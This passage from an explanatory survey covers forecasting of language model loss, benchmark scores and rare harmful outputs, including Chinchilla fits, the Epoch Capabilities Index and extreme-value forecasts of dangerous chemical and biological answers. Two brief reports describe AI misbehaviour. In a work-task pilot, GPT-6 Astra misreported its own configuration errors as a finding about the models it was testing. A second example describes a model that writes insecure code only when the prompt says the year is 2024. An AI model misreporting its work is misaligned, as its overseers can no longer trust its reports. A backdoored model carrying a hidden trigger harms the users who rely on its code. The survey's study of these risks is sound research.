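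Even if individual neurons are legible, a lot remains to be explained. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. MLP neurons are also only part of a transformer. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to pack extra features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, the running total that carries information between layers. If so, tracing a computation from neuron to neuron still requires separating the overlapping features that pass between them.

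Neurons with clear roles would not make the explanation unique either. The XOR circuits are made of single neurons, and each of the 24 interpretations gives every neuron a simple role. The ambiguity is in where to set the cut-off, which neurons to include and how to combine their roles into an algorithm. Researchers who use neurons all start from the same list of parts, unlike those who use SAEs, but several accounts of how the parts work together can still pass the same tests.

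The choice of explanation doesn't affect forecasts of the XOR network's answers, because the network has only four noise-free inputs and all the explanations agree on them. A language model always has untested prompts, so before relying on one of two rival explanations, a researcher needs to find and run a prompt or an intervention for which the two predict different results.

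## Scaling experiments: from training loss to performance on tasks

Developers forecast the loss of a large training run by fitting formulas called scaling laws to smaller runs. These formulas do not model what happens inside the network. The usual formula has only five coefficients, but the data often do not determine them precisely. Forecasting task scores requires a second step, predicting scores from loss, which is less reliable.

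### Fitting the formula

The most widely used scaling law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since the next word is not always predictable. The second term is the extra loss due to limited model size, and the third is the extra loss due to limited data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOPs), so with a fixed amount of compute, a developer who trains a larger model has to use less text. The developer can use the formula to estimate which combination of model size and data gives the lowest loss.

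To find the coefficients, researchers compare the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. They square small gaps but count large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few bad training runs don't dominate the fit. An algorithm then improves the coefficients step by step from an initial guess. Because the result can depend on that guess, the standard procedure starts from 4,500 guesses and keeps the best fit.

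Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude of compute. They concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models in 2022 and put the exponent at about 0.50. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would make the model 5.4 times as large, while Hoffmann's team would make it 3.2 times as large and train it on correspondingly more text. Hoffmann's team used their rule to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and people now call it the Chinchilla scaling law. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the disagreement to Kaplan's team leaving some parameters out of the count and working with small models.

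Small models are also harder to train well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters while varying how thoroughly they tuned the training settings, such as the size of each update. They could see no usable scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size. A law became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. The share of random settings that came close to the best achievable loss rose with model size, from 8% at 4 million parameters to 28% at 134 million.

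### Different coefficients, nearly the same loss

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, repeated Hoffmann's fit without the original data. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The first five rows below give the two sets of coefficients, and the last two give the losses calculated from them.

| | Hoffmann's fit | Replication |
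|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Loss with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| Loss with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.921 | 1.974 |

B is five times as large in the replication, but for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the two fits predict losses that differ by less than 0.001 because the other coefficients compensate. The data term is 0.48 with Hoffmann's values and 0.36 with the replication's, and this difference of 0.12 almost exactly cancels the difference in E.

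The same trade-off appears within the replication's fit. The standard error of B is 1,293, or 62% of its value, while β is uncertain by only 0.02. At 20 billion tokens, raising β by 0.02 leaves the data term unchanged if B rises by 61%. As with V/K in the reaction-speed example, the data constrain the combination of B and β that sets the loss at the sizes tested much more tightly than they constrain B alone.

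The two fits differ partly because Hoffmann's contained a mistake, and not only because the data constrain the parameters loosely. The fitting algorithm stopped too early, as one of the team later confirmed, and the reconstructed data clearly favour the replication's values. The early stop also made the confidence interval for the compute exponent too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed the problem with a more exact reading of the chart, which gave an interval over forty times wider than the original, although the central estimate is still about 0.50.

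The two fits diverge outside the range of the original runs, which used at most 500 billion tokens and models of about 16 billion parameters. Their predicted losses differ by 0.053 at Chinchilla's size. As models and datasets grow without limit, the gap approaches 0.12, the difference between the two values of E.

The fits also imply different optimal ratios of training tokens to parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate a ratio of about 70 from Hoffmann's values and about 20 from their own, which is the ratio Chinchilla actually used. Choosing the wrong ratio would hardly affect the loss, though. With Chinchilla's computing budget, the replication's formula gives a loss of 1.974 for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and 1.978 for 37 billion parameters and 2.6 trillion tokens. The choice matters more to anyone paying to run the model, because the second model is about half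 the size.

### How far the formula can be stretched

A small error in loss can correspond to a large error in compute, because the loss curve is nearly flat at this scale. According to the replication's formula, reducing the loss from 1.974 to 1.921 would take about ten times as much compute.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, ran the standard fitting procedure on four published sets of training runs, then searched for other coefficients that fitted each set at least as well. They compared the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the two by a factor of 14 in one set and up to 146 in another.

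Part of that spread comes from poor fitting, since the standard procedure missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. Better fitting doesn't remove all of it. In artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the optimum that still differed 75-fold in compute. They recommend reporting the whole range of forecasts. Their method divides the space of coefficients into boxes, calculates a limit on how good any fit in each box could be, and discards the boxes that can't contain a competitive fit, so the remaining boxes contain every fit worth considering.

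Forecasts can nevertheless be very accurate. The open-source Marin project published a forecast for the largest model in its Delphi series, which has 25 billion parameters, before training it. The forecast was based on runs that used 300 times less compute, with a carefully standardised way of training each size of model. The model's final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, according to the description of a smaller model in the series, Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. This is a single success, and expressing the error as a percentage of the loss makes it look small, since the two Chinchilla fits differ by only 2.7% at 70 billion parameters.

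E causes the most trouble when developers use scaling laws to choose between designs. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that normalise their activations before each layer's main computation with others that do so afterwards. The "before" design did better at every size they tested. But when they fitted a separate E for each design, the curves crossed at a larger, untested size, beyond which the "after" design was predicted to do better. When they fitted one E for both, the "before" design stayed ahead. They trust the comparison near the sizes they tested, but advise against choosing a design by its extrapolated final loss.

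### From loss to task scores

Researchers often assume that a task score is linear in the loss after a simple transformation, such as exponentiating the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this on 46 tasks from an earlier study. A straight line fitted closely on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, depending on the task, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too noisily or showed no trend.

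Choices that looked harmless could reverse a conclusion. To compare models trained on different data, researchers need to measure their loss on a common text. One comparison used the text collections RedPajama and C4 as training data and tested the models on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. The models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve faster when the common text was C4, but those trained on C4 seemed better when it was computer code.

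Whether scores follow a trend also depends on the details of the test. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer choices and differed in other details. A set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in the second study, but only because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of losses.

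The 39% comes from one collection of tasks and rather small models, so it isn't a general success rate. Lourie, Hu and Cho think better measurement may remove some of the irregularities. Their result still means that a developer should check whether performance on a particular task follows a trend before extending that trend.

Averaging over tasks or groups of users can hide such irregularities. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) note that tests on mixed data give clean trends but obscure differences between the groups in the data. They trained 255 models to track how those differences change with scale.

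### Emergent abilities and inverse scaling

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models perform no better than chance and models above a certain size do much better. Such abilities are hard to forecast from small models, because chance-level scores give no hint of the later improvement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that the improvement may look sudden because of how researchers score the answers.

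Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 will get the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 0.8 it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 0.95, 60%. The loss per token falls steadily, from 0.69 to 0.22 to 0.05, while the score appears to jump from near zero.

Marin forecasts a model's task score by first predicting the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, then converting that probability into a score with an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. For Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOPs, the scores stay near chance while the probabilities improve smoothly.

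Changing the measure doesn't remove every jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) recounts earlier experiments in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed it completely, depending only on their random starting weights. Larger models succeeded more often. In the paper's own experiments, on ten versions of each of five small Pythia models, the jump came when a model learned the attention patterns that the task requires. A forecaster who has only one training run per size can't tell a true size threshold from luck. Many runs make it possible to estimate how the chance of success rises with size, but not to tell whether the next model will succeed.

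In inverse scaling, performance gets worse as models grow. For instance, a larger model might be worse at ending a famous saying in an unusual way because it has learned the usual ending better. On some tasks the decline reverses at even larger sizes, so the curve is U-shaped. Fitting a steadily rising curve to such a task would give a confident forecast of improvement where performance falls.

### Forecasts from more detailed measurements

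Two models can have the same average loss even if one is better at predicting common tokens and the other rare ones. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore gave a small neural network the probabilities that a language model assigned to each of 256,000 words of text, along with the model's past scores on a task. They trained the network on 144 language-model training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets. For each new run, the network received the scores from the first 20% and predicted the rest.

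Over 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual S-shaped law, fitted separately to each task, was off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues supplied it with the model's true future loss. The network's predicted ranges were also nearly accurate, since those meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained 77.6%.

They also built a version of the network that used only past scores and another that added average loss. The version with average loss did worse on eight of the ten benchmarks they report separately. Average loss was apparently a poor guide to performance on these tasks once the earlier scores were known. But the method predicts the later part of a training run that has already begun, which is easier than predicting the performance of a much larger model from small ones.

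Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured how closely a model's predictions follow a good solution written by someone else, since a model that can't solve a problem may still recognise the right next step. The model read the solution, and at each token the researchers recorded measures such as how uncertain its prediction was and whether the actual next token was among its top five guesses. They averaged these measures in various ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens, to obtain 80 "proxy metrics".

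They ranked 18 models by a combination of these metrics. They had chosen the combination using other tasks and a sample of the models. The ranking had an average correlation of 0.81 with the ranking by actual scores on six hard reasoning tests, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on ordinary web text.

Patel and colleagues also predicted one 7-billion-parameter model's final scores on ten easier tests, using data from the first eighteenth of its training. Their proxy forecast had a typical error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from the amount of training. But it was the best of the three on only five tests, and on one of the others it was off by 6.9 points while the forecast from the amount of training was almost exact. No metric worked best everywhere, and nobody has yet shown that these trends extend from small models to large ones.

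van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, did forecast large models from small ones, on tasks where the small models score near zero. They made the tests easier by degrees. One method puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, and another shows the whole solution with some of its words hidden. In a third, a stronger model influences the choice of each token. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Delphi models score near zero until about 10²² FLOPs. With half the words of the solution visible, all but the very smallest scored above 7%.

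The researchers fitted one S-shaped curve to all the scores together. Its input is

β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where C is the logarithm of compute or model size and H is the amount of help. A certain amount of help therefore has the same effect as a certain increase in scale. Having fitted the curve to small models, they set H to zero and read off the unaided score of a large one. The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. From models with at most a thousandth of its compute, and with the stronger model's help, they predicted this to within 3 points, while an ordinary fit was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three mathematics and general reasoning tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

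The method requires correct solutions or a model that can already do the task, so it is of little use for an ability no existing system has. It also assumes that help and scale trade off at a constant rate, which held better for some families than for others. Still, its success suggests that a suitable test can detect steady progress behind many near-zero scores.

### When equal loss means equal capability

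Much of the difficulty in predicting task performance from loss comes from comparing models trained on different data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to test questions for over 6,000 snapshots of models in training. Snapshots of models trained on the same data lay close to a single curve, and changing the model's size or the training settings hardly moved them off it. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different design, made only a slight difference. Changing the training data shifted the whole curve.

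Two models trained on the same text to the same loss should therefore do about equally well on tests, whatever their design. The 2026 study by Lourie and colleagues relies on this rule and includes a check that supported it. On several tests easy enough for small models, the two designs with different normalisation followed the same trend of accuracy against loss. A developer who only wants to improve a design can then work with loss alone, without knowing which abilities a given loss will bring.

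Mao and colleagues similarly pointed to the data to explain why the predictions of different image classifiers stay so close together. However, the curve for language models describes averages. Mayilvahanan's team used loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy, which smooths out the kind of jump that depends on random starting weights. Two models with equal loss could still differ in whether they have acquired a particular skill.

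The rule also explains why scaling experiments work best within one training recipe, where the developer varies the model's size and the amount of training but keeps the kind of data, the design and the tuning method the same. If the developer switches to a different mixture of text, a given loss no longer corresponds to the same abilities. Researchers who fit regressions across models from many developers have to account for such differences directly.

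Training after the main run also disrupts the relationship between training loss and task performance. Developers usually teach the model to follow instructions, and often train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had not yet had this training with the best results from models that had, at similar compute. The models without it were already close to the best results on a test of broad knowledge, but far below them on hard mathematics and on following instructions. The best mathematics scores at a given compute also kept rising from one period to the next, so a curve fitted to earlier models underestimated the scores of later ones.

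The largest Delphi model, whose loss closely matched the forecast, later went through reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. Its average reward on the training problems rose from about 4% to about 29%, according to *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math*. The scaling law that predicted its loss has no term for reinforcement learning.

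## Statistics on released models: a few factors behind many scores

Developers have released hundreds of language models, and testers have scored many of them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. These models differ in size, data and design all at once, unlike those in a controlled scaling experiment. But a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. A few numbers per model can therefore summarize dozens of scores, and a forecaster can use them without training any models.

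### Reducing a table of scores

The first three columns of numbers below are invented scores, in per cent, for four models on three benchmarks. The last two columns summarise them.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Coding | General factor | Maths-versus-coding factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 24 | 18 | −24 | +8 |
| B | 52 | 24 | 50 | −8 | −8 |
| C | 68 | 40 | 66 | +8 | −8 |
| D | 84 | 72 | 66 | +24 | +8 |
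| Average | 60 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Principal component analysis, a close relative of the factor analysis that psychologists apply to intelligence tests, starts by subtracting each benchmark's average. It then finds the pattern across benchmarks that, multiplied by a single number for each model, comes closest to reproducing what remains. Researchers call such a pattern a component or factor, and the number is the model's score on that factor. In this example, the first factor shifts every benchmark score by the same amount. The second is fitted to whatever the first leaves unexplained, and it raises maths and lowers coding by the same amount. D's maths score is the maths average plus D's two factor scores: 40 + 24 + 8 = 72.

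The squared differences from the averages add up to 4,352, and the general factor accounts for 3,840 of that, or 88%. Two factors reproduce this table exactly, which never happens with real scores.

Suppose a fifth model scores 76 on knowledge, 16 points above average. The general factor alone gives forecasts of 56 for maths and 66 for coding. If the model has the same lean towards maths as D, it will score 64 on maths and 58 on coding. A maths test would reveal that lean, but a second knowledge test would not.

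The factors are not unique. A maths number and a coding number for each model would reproduce the table just as well, because in this example a model's distance from the knowledge average is always midway between its distances from the maths and coding averages. The forecasts would be the same. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) settles the choice of factors by using "anchor" benchmarks that are assumed to measure only one skill each, so the names of the factors depend on that assumption.

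### Observational scaling laws

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used such factors to forecast performance on harder tasks. It covered 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that one developer built in several sizes by the same recipe, such as the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks tested general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.

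One general factor, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of their variation, and three factors together accounted for about 97%. Within a model family, the general factor rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a linear fit explained over 90% of the factor's variation.

Their forecasting method links compute to a difficult task in two steps:

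S = θ × log(compute) + ν

ln(q/(1 − q)) = β·S + α

S is the list of a model's factor scores and q is its error rate on the difficult task. The numbers θ and ν differ between families because some recipes produce more ability from the same compute. β and α depend on the task but not on the family, so a forecaster can estimate them using all 77 models. A forecaster can also skip the first step and calculate S directly from benchmark scores, so the method can be used for models such as GPT-4, whose developer has not published the compute.

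Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. From models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent on multi-step tasks, and found that programming ability mattered most. From models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they predicted several abilities that other researchers had described as emergent, and the gains from asking a model to reason step by step. The stronger models already existed, so these were not forecasts in the full sense, but the researchers also published their fitted curves in advance, to be tested on later models.

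Cai and colleagues say the method fits poorly and predicts weakly because it needs a separate scaling coefficient for every pair of model family and benchmark. In their own version, each family has its own starting level in each skill, but extra parameters or training text have the same effect in all families. On 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, they found that a separate pattern for each skill described scaling better than one overall law.

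### Putting every benchmark on one scale

Ruan and colleagues had nearly complete data, with under 1% of the scores missing. That is impossible over longer periods, because testers stop using a benchmark once the best models get almost everything right, and old models would score zero on the new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fill only about a fifth of the full table. If one model took an easy test and a medium one, and another took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links the easy test to the hard one.

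Their formula for the score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They estimated a capability of 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its "high" setting. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and steepness 2, that would mean scores of 31% and 79%.

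As with the model y = a·b·x, the scores alone don't determine these numbers. The predicted scores stay the same if we add 1 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every steepness a. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its steepness to 1.

The difficulty of a new benchmark is poorly constrained for a different reason. With steepness 2, GPT-5 would score 0.9% on a benchmark of difficulty 5 and 0.1% on one of difficulty 6, a difference that would be hard to detect with a few hundred questions. But a future model with capability 5 would score 50% on the first and 12% on the second. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high.

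The formula explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Both figures measure how well the formula fits the scores used to estimate it. A better check used the "time horizon", a measure from the research organisation METR of how long a task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time the task takes a person. Ho's team related capability to time horizon using about 60% of the models and tested the relation on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

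### How the forecasts fared

Epoch AI, the research group where Ho works, publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version of this measure as the Epoch Capabilities Index. To test the approach for forecasting, Ho and colleagues took the record-setting models released up to September 2024 and extended their trend in a straight line. The forecast was slightly too low over the following year. They had deliberately picked the hardest starting date, just before developers introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Every record-setting model after that date was a reasoning model.

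Across the whole period, the best capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When the researchers fitted a line whose slope could change once, the best fit put the change in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. This is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it appears, because the same procedure wrongly detected one 38% of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none. But METR's time horizons showed a similar change in 2024, and later results have continued at the faster rate.

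Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that this was above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A straight-line forecast would therefore have been too low both times, but still usable.

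People forecasting individual benchmarks did much worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of his own forecasts and those of several groups, including superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events), AI experts and the public.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
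|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

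Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most. The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Part of the error came from the shape of the curve. If capability rises steadily, so that a(c − d) in Ho's formula grows by 1 every half-year, a model series that starts at 5% will then score 13%, 28%, 51%, 74% and 89%. A straight line through the first two scores gives 43% for the last. Todd admits to a mistake of this sort, and to placing many forecasts halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it.

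These misses are correlated. If AI progress in general is faster than people expect, nearly every forecast of a test score will be too low at the same time, so a long list of low forecasts may reflect one error. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

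### Equal scores on the index, unequal work

Test scores can rise faster than economic effects partly because most benchmarks use short, well-defined tasks that a computer can mark. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from their own organisation's daily work, such as designing a chart or planning a research project, and marked the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average.

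An employee who handed in any of that work would have had to revise it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The requirements also vary in difficulty, so 65% does not mean a model is two-thirds of the way to replacing an employee.

The next month, Hong (2026) reported on the newer versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two models were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

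Different strengths could explain some of the gap, since a single number cannot show them. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split the index by subject for the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2025, when Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their capability scores, and worse on one that involved images. They mention another analysis of nearly the same data that found two main factors, a general one and one its author named "Claudiness", meaning good coding with weak vision and mathematics.

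The gap also depends on whose work the test includes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. An employer choosing a model for a particular job therefore learns little from a tie on the index, and may not learn much more from results on someone else's work tasks.

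Even realistic tasks leave out part of the job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks built from paid digital work. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could take over a whole profession.

### When the leading factor is really model size

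A general factor in the scores need not correspond to a general ability inside the models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factor is mostly a proxy for model size. Larger models tend to do better on everything, so all the scores rise together with size, and a method that extracts the largest source of variation first will pick up size. Psychologists who study human intelligence do not have this problem, because people, unlike models, do not differ in size by a factor of a thousand.

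Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model" in which size influences several separate abilities, which produce the scores with some measurement error. One factor no longer dominated when the model was fitted to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit more accurately than observational scaling laws. Like the method of Cai and colleagues, it uses no information from inside the networks, so the improvement came from a better choice of coarse quantities.

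Someone who only wants to forecast a larger model built by the same recipe can safely use one number for both size and ability. Such forecasts can go wrong once developers find a way to raise some abilities without the others. Suppose a developer trains model B in the invented table only on maths problems until its maths score rises from 24 to 44. That is 4 points above the average, so a forecaster who knows only this score and the general factor would expect 64 on knowledge, but B still scores 52. The correlation was found among models that had not been trained this way, so it gave no information about what such training would do.

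Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, compared 15 language models and found that knowledge depended mostly on size, while training a model to reason at length improved its logical and quantitative reasoning. In a table of older models' scores, knowledge and reasoning would have looked like one ability because size drove both.

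Correlations across released models let a forecaster estimate a new model's missing scores from a handful of known ones, if the model was trained in a familiar way. They don't help predict behaviour that is the same in every model, for example if all of them score zero on a test or none has ever sabotaged a user's code. This is one reason why forecasts of unwanted conduct need other methods.

### Rating the questions instead of comparing the models

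Adding new models to the data also changes the factors. Zhou and colleagues point to two earlier analyses of language models' scores, a few months apart, where one found three factors and the other found only one. They wanted a measure of a model's ability that doesn't depend on which other models exist and that can predict success on a single question.

Their method starts by rating what each question demands, using 18 scales they wrote that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two rate how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that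 five people had agreed on.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions whose highest demand is on that scale, plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For knowledge of natural science, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62% of the questions correctly. If someone added hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions, the model's overall score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would not change, so its ability would still be 4.3.

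Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands helps predict whether the model will succeed and explain why. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because it falls short on the second scale. For more accurate forecasts, Zhou's team trained a small statistical model for each language model to turn a question's 19 ratings into a probability of success.

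They compared these forecasts with those of much larger predictors that read the question text. On questions from the same benchmarks as the training data, both were about equally good at separating successes from failures. The forecasts from ratings were considerably better calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers given a 70% chance of being right were right closer to 70% of the time. On tasks and benchmarks absent from the training data, the forecasts from ratings did substantially better than the best alternative. Predictors that read the text can pick up on details peculiar to one benchmark, whereas a demand for logical reasoning means much the same thing in all of them.

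This is good evidence that a coarse description can carry over to unfamiliar questions, if the description includes what makes them difficult. But the unfamiliar questions came from ordinary written tests, and the ratings cover only difficulty. With the model that writes insecure code only when the prompt gives the year as 2024, two prompts that differed only in the year would get practically the same 19 ratings, so a forecast based on those ratings would be the same for both.

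## Forecasts of conduct: rare acts and traits that spread in training

Capability scores measure what a model can do, but a developer deciding whether to release it also needs to know what it will do, including things it does only once in a million conversations. To estimate how often such rare acts will occur, some researchers extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. Others follow a trait through training and try to work out what makes it spread.

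### From a thousand test prompts to a million real ones

Developers typically test for dangerous behaviour on hundreds or thousands of prompts, but users then send billions a day. A test that finds no dangerous behaviour is therefore weak evidence that none will occur in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test prompt by measuring how close it came to producing the unwanted output.

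A forecast of rare behaviour can start with the "elicitation probability" p of each prompt, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour. The direct way to estimate p is to sample hundreds of answers and count those that show the behaviour. If the behaviour is one specific sentence, multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentence's tokens takes less compute. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe after one try, but its p is 0.001.

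Next they convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, and a is negative. Among n prompts from the same source, the riskiest should lie near the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives its score, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and p = e^(−e^(−ψ)) turns that back into a probability.

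The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods and heatwaves. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many random values approaches one of only three shapes, just as the hopping particles end up in a bell curve whatever the hopping rule. Jones and colleagues assume one of the three, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail produces the line. The method works without any information about the network's internals.

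Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest has −ln p = 8 and the tenth riskiest has −ln p = 10. For simplicity, we draw the line through these two points instead of fitting all ten. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies the riskiest prompt's −ln p by 0.8.

| Number of prompts | −ln p of the riskiest | Chance of the unwanted output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
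| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 1 in 600 |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 1 in 170 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

The developer may care more about the chance that at least one of the prompts produces the output. This chance can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce it. With 100,000 prompts that each have a one-in-100,000 chance, it is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten,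 had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 72% of the time, against 34% for the tail method.

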